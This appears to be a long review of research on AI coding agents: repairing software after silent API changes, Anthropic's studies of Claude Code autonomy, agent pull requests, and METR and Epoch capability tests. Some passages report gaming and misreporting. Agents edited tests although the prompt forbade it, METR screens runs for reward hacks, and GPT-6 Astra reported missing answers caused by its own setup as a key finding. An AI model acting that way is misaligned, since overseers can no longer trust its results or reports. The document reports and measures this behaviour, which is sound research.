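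Some of those passes came from editing the tests, even though the prompt forbade it. After the researchers removed all test edits, the four systems based on Claude Code fell to 19.7–24.4%, while GPT-5.2 in Codex kept 49.7%. When the harness blocked test edits during the run, Kimi K2.5 still repaired 41.5%. Kimi could therefore repair many more projects than its first attempt suggested, but it had edited tests when the harness allowed it.

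| Benchmark | What the agent knows at the start | Tasks | Best result without extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitChameleon 2.0 | The version to write for | 328 | 51.2% |
| DepRepair | The upgrade, from a set of ten popular libraries | 95 | 87.4% |
| Update from Hell | The upgrade, but not what it breaks | 203 | 49.3% |
| Who Broke Me? | The error message, but not what changed | 100 | 60.0% |
| RepoRescue | Only the project and its failing environment | 193 | 51.8%, or 49.7% without test edits |

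The scores can't be used to rank difficulty, because the projects and models differ. None of these tests covers the first recovery step, because somebody has already found that the software is broken, or decided to upgrade it, before the agent starts.

### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

A passing test suite is weak evidence that software still works after a silent API change. *RepoRescue* tried 34 abandoned Python projects in realistic use after they had been repaired and had passed their tests, and only 22 worked. Luo and colleagues recount a similar problem at Spotify, which reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in production.

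*Accepted but Wrong* measures how much a better check would help catch wrong repairs. The researchers built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, SQLite and the JavaScript runtime Node.js. For each task, they ran every repair that could be assembled from a menu of code fragments and counted how many wrong ones a given check accepted. A check with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen from the release note cut this to 6.5%.

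In the NumPy example, the typical input would be a count of 100, and the extra input would be a count above 16,777,216. The extra input takes a few seconds to write, but only for someone who has read about the change and worked out how it affects this program.

The result is less clear for code that models write freely. With the extra input, the share of wrong programs accepted fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap commercial model. The estimate for GPT-5.6-luna is rough because the model made few mistakes. Its mistakes were evidently harder to catch, though, so stronger agents may need stronger checks.

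Tests written without a release note do much worse. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) had three older models write tests for every place where a Java project used a library, then ran the tests before and after an upgrade. The best setup detected 27 of 89 breaking changes. Most of the detected changes caused crashes, and the tests largely missed changes in behaviour.

An agent can't rely on release notes alone to find silent changes, because many are never listed there. *Who Broke Me?* cites a 2017 study of Java libraries in which only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities were documented.

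### Live services

There is hardly any direct evidence about how agents repair software when a remote service changes its API. Researchers outside a payment company can't run the same test on two versions of its service, as they can by installing two versions of pandas, and waiting for the service to change could take months. *TimeWarp* (2026) makes the same point about testing agents on live websites, where the correct answer to a task may also change while researchers wait.

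A simulated service is easier to control than a real one but leaves out some important failures. According to *SilentProbe* (2026), some real APIs silently discard a parameter. Documentation would not mention this, so a simulator built from it would not reproduce the failure. For instance, if a travel service ignored a price limit, it would return a normal-looking list of flights, some of them over the limit.

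*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed old requests to 113 live servers and completed 938 of them. When the outcome differed from the recording, the request had nearly always succeeded but returned different content. Some of these differences are new data, such as today's weather, so an agent can't treat every difference as a fault.

Agents also tend to continue when they have reason to suspect an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a study of 15 real APIs, agents received a warning that a result looked wrong, but many mentioned the warning and gave a number anyway. Wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when a short instruction allowed agents to answer "cannot be determined". These agents were answering questions, not repairing code, but a maintenance agent would need the same willingness to stop.

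*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a repair test. Its agents build software for a client whose API doesn't match its published documentation, for example by returning true or false where the documentation specifies "yes" or "no". The client never fixes the API, so the agent has to discover each fault by trying requests and then write code that handles it. However, the faults are planned and repeatable, and there seems to be no benchmark yet in which the agent has to notice that a real service used by a working program has changed.

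### Holloran's eight repositories

Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a setup in which agents do have to find their own maintenance work. A timer on a Mac mini starts Claude Code five times a day. A lead agent, running on Claude Opus, then looks through eight of Holloran's repositories and makes a list of tasks in a fixed order:

1. Repositories whose main version is failing its automatic checks.
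2. Proposed changes that fail their checks.
3. Proposed changes on which Holloran has commented.
4. Open issues, with the highest priority first.
5. Follow-up ideas from earlier changes, which the agent turns into new issues.

The lead agent gives each task to a worker running on Claude Sonnet, which edits a fresh copy of the code and runs the repository's checks. A separate Opus process then reviews the changes without seeing the worker's reasoning, and the worker fixes any problems until the review finds no more. The agents repair failing checks and update Dependabot's proposals without being asked each time. They can't approve or merge anything, and Holloran merges every change.

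If Dependabot proposed pandas 2.0 for one of these repositories, the missing append function would probably cause a check to fail, and the proposal would join the list as a second-priority task. The NumPy counter would pass its checks, so that proposal would stay off the list and go to Holloran looking like any other. In one November run, the agents opened 36 proposals and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours, which leaves only minutes for each. A person reading that quickly is unlikely to notice a change in number types.

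If a remote service began to require a new key, the change would be easier to handle, as long as a check failed. When a task depends on a setting that only Holloran can change, the agents assign the task to Holloran and write down the question instead of guessing.

Holloran doesn't report how many of the repairs involved API changes, or how many merged changes later turned out to be wrong. But the account suggests that agents can reliably detect obvious failures when a person has already decided where they should look. The lead agent also writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, so that later runs can use the lesson. After five months there were 98 notes, some of which corrected earlier ones.

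## Who makes the decisions in everyday use of Claude Code

Holloran's agents start on a timer and work with nobody watching. Many people instead give Claude Code a prompt, let it work for a while, then write another. Anthropic published two studies of this kind of use in 2026. The February study measured how long the agent works between human messages, and the June study examined who makes the decisions.

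### Planning and execution decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For privacy reasons, no researcher read the transcripts. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into two kinds and attributed each one to Claude or to the user.

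Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. In the password reset example, a user who says that links must expire after an hour has made a planning decision. If Claude then puts the expiry check in a new file and runs one test instead of the whole suite, it has made two execution decisions.

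On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

That summary is fair, but it doesn't establish who chose the subtasks. "Add password reset" and "build the token table first" both count as planning decisions under this definition, so a user could reach 70% mostly by supplying goals and corrections while Claude picked most of the subtasks. The method also gives trivial and important decisions equal weight. If Claude makes links last a whole day without mentioning it, the classifier may treat that as just another line of code and not list it as a decision.

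### More work per prompt for experts

A typical session had about four turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. According to Anthropic, about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about 1 in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

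The classifier also rated each user's apparent expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Claude typically took about five actions and produced 600 words of output in response to a novice's prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

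Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After controlling for the kind of task, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

Experts also succeeded more often. The strictest measure required the classifier to judge the session a success and to find hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novice sessions met it 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28–33% of the time. This result warrants caution because one signal of expertise is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly could make its user look like a novice.

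 Nor could Anthropic observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

### Forty-five seconds, with a long tail

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

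It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second reason is right, hobby projects probably also explain part of the earlier rise.

Outside data show the same pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their agent logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies on Jellyfish's analytics platform, reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

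One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. Another only checked for something new every ten minutes. A faster model can also do the same work in a shorter turn.

### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

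These trends are compatible because new and experienced users supervise differently. A newcomer who is asked to approve every edit can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt if Claude starts rewriting the wrong file. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

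The most experienced users may have been unusual from the start, though. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Newer figures suggest that users care much more about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic was arguing for fewer permission requests, and most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. But Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern. The tool call Claude uses to leave plan mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

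Approval rates have been a weaker sign of trust since August 14, 2026, when Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on several plans, so a user can now skip manual approval without choosing to.

### When Claude stops to ask

Claude also limits its own turns by asking questions. The February study sorted its reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
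| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments. Some of the stops are weak evidence of such awareness, because an agent that lacks a key for an email service has to ask for one however confident it is.

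Baumann and colleagues found the opposite: users interrupted in 3.5–5.2% of turns, while Claude asked for clarification in only about 3%. The difference may come from how clarifications were counted. Their example of a clarification uses a tool for asking the user structured questions, and counting only those calls would miss questions that Claude writes as ordinary text.

### Do models get less autonomy than they can handle?

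Anthropic infers from the February study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

The first of the three arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when a new model came out. If the models' abilities had been the only limit, each release should have produced a jump. This argument is the best of the three, although users may also need time to discover what a new model can do. In the Jellyfish data, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90, within the range of the previous model.

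Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that staff gave Claude Code more independence as its results improved, but doesn't show that they were giving it less than it could handle.

The third is a comparison between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a human would need. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 40 minutes, in which case the longest turns would already match the time horizon. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, and few developers would leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time.

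Some turns are also short because many requests are small. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and 12.6% concerned routine Git operations. An agent can save a change in 20 seconds, and the task doesn't require it to work alone for longer.

Users also stay involved to check the agent's work. Users in SWE-chat interrupted or objected after half of all prompts, and only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into commits. If an agent misunderstands a request at the start, a developer who checks after five minutes loses much less work than one who checks after two hours. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code had a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when human and agent both contributed. The projects may have differed, and neither figure includes the developer's time outside the session,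 but the figures give little reason to think that users waste money by staying involved.

Besides wasting time, failures can introduce security risks. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people. A developer might accept that risk in a hobby project but not in a payment system. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

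A study of OpenAI's Codex supports a weaker version of Anthropic's claim. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared how much text people generated with Codex and with ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text among OpenAI's staff, 63.3% among users at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. They argue that if the model's ability alone determined adoption, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. They attribute the differences partly to access to files, workers' skills and whether review is available.

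OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, so other users' timidity doesn't fully explain the gap. Users could probably give agents more autonomy than they do now, mainly on tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, a better verifier would give users a reason to allow longer runs, while simply encouraging them to trust the agent would not.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

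In both Anthropic studies, the company examined its own product and used its own model to produce many of the labels. Outsiders can't read those sessions, but they can see the pull requests that agents submit to public projects on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 such pull requests from five agents, about 90% of them from Codex. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an expanded version with 932,791 pull requests, although it adds less than six weeks of data and ends on August 1, 2025.

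For the first version, the researchers compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones from the same group of popular projects. The fourth column below leaves out pull requests that projects had neither accepted nor rejected, most of which were presumably still open.

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, of those decided | Median time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
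| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

Every agent does worse than the human developers in both columns, but the undecided cases make the gap look larger than it is for Copilot and Cursor. Copilot also opens a pull request before doing the work, so its failed attempts are public, while a person can discard a bad first try privately. The Claude Code figure is based on only 101 pull requests.

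Agents did best at documentation. Projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of humans'. The agents' code changes tended to be structurally simpler than human ones. One developer submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one in three years. These findings all predate the current models by more than a year.

### Unattended use in late 2026

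The June study excludes runs started by a program and use through other companies' code editors, so the 70% figure describes sessions in which a person was there to make decisions. Anthropic calls the program-started runs "a substantial share of activity" and has not yet measured them in the same way. Their omission matters more as Claude Code gains ways to work without a developer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it can schedule its own future work, run unattended in the cloud and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

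The best public data on autonomous runs come from GitHub's cloud agents, which work on their own after receiving a request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions collected up to September 29, 2026, nearly all of them by Copilot. A session is a single run, and sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls, compared with about ten actions per prompt in Anthropic's study.

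Even these agents rarely start without a specific request. About 87% of sessions began with a comment, a review, a written prompt or an assigned issue. Alerts and failed automatic checks started just over 2%. Most of the rest came through integrations with programs such as Slack, where a person or another program might have made the request. Daily sessions fell from about 3,000 in early April to about 840 by September, but developers may have moved to other agents, since the dataset covers only one platform.

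Codex users are delegating larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6% and notes that a model estimated the hours. Users count if they made just one such request, so the figure doesn't show that long jobs are typical. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. As The Next Web points out, all the study's statistics come from OpenAI, which has the same interest in Codex that Anthropic has in Claude Code.

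People often don't formally review the finished work either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* examined 268 agent pull requests that projects merged in July and August 2026, and found no human reviewer other than the author for 54.5% of them (55.6% for Claude Code). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a study in which automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted agents.

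Even when a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who ran the agent may have checked the code before merging it. Human pull requests often lack a recorded review too. In the 2025 AIDev sample, 75.3% of them had none, compared with 58.2% of those by agents. But a person who wrote a change has at least seen it once. By December 1, 2026, Amplifying (2026) could identify an agent's mark on 17.8% of a sample of new public pull requests.

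## How large a task agents can finish alone: the METR and Epoch tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research institute Epoch AI have tested how large a task an agent can finish without a developer, whereas records of everyday use show only how long developers leave an agent to work. METR mostly uses self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Epoch uses tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish METR tasks that take a person about a week, but none of the six models Epoch tested met its standard for employees.

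### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR chose this measure because it had noticed that agents often had more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge that single steps require. In its tests, METR supplies the top-level goal, the agent chooses the subtasks and fixes its own mistakes, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

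METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
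2. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and text.
3. Software flags runs that may contain reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. Several human reviewers then check those runs.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the points where it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which comes to the same thing as

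*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time *t* at which (*h*/*t*)ᵏ equals 4, because an 80% chance means four successes for every failure.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would write in several attempts.

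METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this definition, Cursor could get more done by adding agents to its swarm without lengthening the underlying model's time horizon.

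### A worked example: GPT-5

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that links to METR's report on the model.

If GPT-5 instead had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, the rule Ord tried on METR's data, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes would be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/137. That chance is 80% when *t* = 137 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 44 minutes. The reported figure for an 80% chance is little more than half that.

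The table compares the constant-rate rule with the logistic curve that passes through METR's two figures, for which *k* is about 0.81.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 274 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. Either its risk of failing fell during a task, or some tasks were much harder than others of the same length.

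Differences in difficulty seem to explain at least part of the gap. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Zhao proved that success curves can't separate the two explanations, but the proof doesn't cover evidence from repeated attempts at the same task. The risk of failure may also fall during a task.

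This means some jobs will probably fail every time, so retrying a failed job helps less than a developer might expect from a 50% success rate.

OpenAI's earlier o3 model shows the same pattern as GPT-5. The forum post gives o3 a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 30. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% reliability would put its horizon at half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

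The 137-minute estimate is also uncertain. METR's later table lists it as 138 minutes, with a confidence interval of 68 to 281, and a larger set of tasks raised it to 214. The 25-minute figure should be compared with the older estimate, since comparing it with the newer one would exaggerate the gap.

### From one hour to sixteen

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes that larger set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The total rose from 170 to 228. These are some of the resulting 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

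| Model | First set of tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so growth looked faster. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent pace depends on which tasks are in the set. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but METR hadn't retested the oldest models.

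The new set was soon too easy. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early March, Cotra (2026) was revising that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

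To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails. If the agent passes nearly every task, the 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. The larger set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

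### The November update

METR published a new round of results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

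*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That pace fits the earlier measurements fairly well. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. METR's original estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Both news accounts say the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, which is closer to the trend METR later measured from 2023 and makes 3.6 look like a small acceleration. The new figure, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 and 89 days, so it isn't clear evidence that growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

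The press figure of a work week is rounded and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. Longer tasks should reduce this uncertainty, but timing people on them is expensive. At the $50–100 an hour that METR paid its earlier testers, one 40-hour attempt, which might fail, would cost $2,000–4,000 before bonuses.

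METR also uses evidence other than time horizons to assess new models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its strong result in one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

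### Are the human times right?

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to do the same tasks, and critics have found many problems with those times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's main collection, it had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid people by the hour, with a speed bonus for the fastest, so most had little financial reason to hurry.

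The testers were also new to the projects they worked on. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from METR's codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

METR defends the trend by arguing that a uniform error in the human times wouldn't change how fast the horizon grows. If every human time were ten times too long, the horizons would be overstated by 3.3 doublings, or about a year of growth at the latest pace. Witkin replies that the error may not be uniform, because an expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might save most of a day on a long one. Correcting for this would shorten the times for long tasks most, which would make the measured growth slower.

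In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some of the likely errors make agents look worse than they are. METR averages only successful human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler included the failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster, the reverse of Witkin's concern. So the doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tasks, but a claim like "GPT-5 can do two-hour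 tasks" could be off by a factor of two or more.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

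This may be partly because METR's testers spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which would reveal little about how hard the task was for an agent. In recordings of 5–15-minute tasks, these steps often took between 25% and 75% of the time. Whatever the cause, about three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within Fithian's flat stretch. The early part of the chart probably makes progress look faster than it was, but that doesn't affect the later rise from one hour to many.

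A curve can also hide odd results when there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included work that no program could score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a goal than fixing a bug is, because a well-built evaluation can still measure something nobody needs to know.

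Accounts of the results partly conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, which contradicts METR's rating.

METR's wording is more reliable, and it describes a marginal pass. It is consistent with the first report if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. Either way, the models improved over the year, but METR would still need a person to decide which evaluations were worth building.

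In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. A program can score a coding task a thousand times, but each new evaluation design takes a researcher's time, and researchers may disagree about it.

The same difficulty affects training. AI companies have improved their models in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

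### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch built its test from tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as the employees do. Graders score each task using a rubric that lists what the finished work must get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average score in October, at 65%. They caution that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to doing the work, because models may be passing the easier items. Every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

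A score of 65% is also less impressive than it sounds. If a task had ten independent rubric items, a model would need to pass each one about 93% of the time to have an even chance of passing all ten. Epoch's percentages are therefore not comparable with METR's 50% horizon, which is based on whether each task was completed.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing had crashed, so there was no error message to alert the agent, and it would have needed the judgement to suspect its own setup.

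In a design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

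That result depends partly on which tasks are left in the test. Before the October report, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops each task once models master it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to models would then be a better measure of progress. By October, Hong and colleagues had described one such task.

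### What clean tasks show about ordinary work

METR's main tasks are "clean", meaning that the instructions are complete and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR's 2025 paper lists several other ways they are easier than ordinary work. The agent rarely has to conserve a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, nobody competes or cooperates with the agent, and little changes unless the agent changes it.

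METR scored its tasks on 16 messiness factors and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. No model reached a 30% success rate on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are more like real work. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the reason for expecting agents to do worse on real work than on tidier test tasks still holds.

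For its later *Research Update* (2025), METR had agents work on existing software projects and compared automatic test results with human reviews. Reviewers checked one randomly chosen attempt per task for faults such as missing functions and inadequate tests, and judged whether a maintainer could merge the code without substantial extra work. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole change than when automatic tests scored it.

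METR doesn't claim that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over jobs with eight-hour days, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and an experienced employee knows far more about the work than METR's testers did. METR also found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates from very different starting points. Horizons for tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter.

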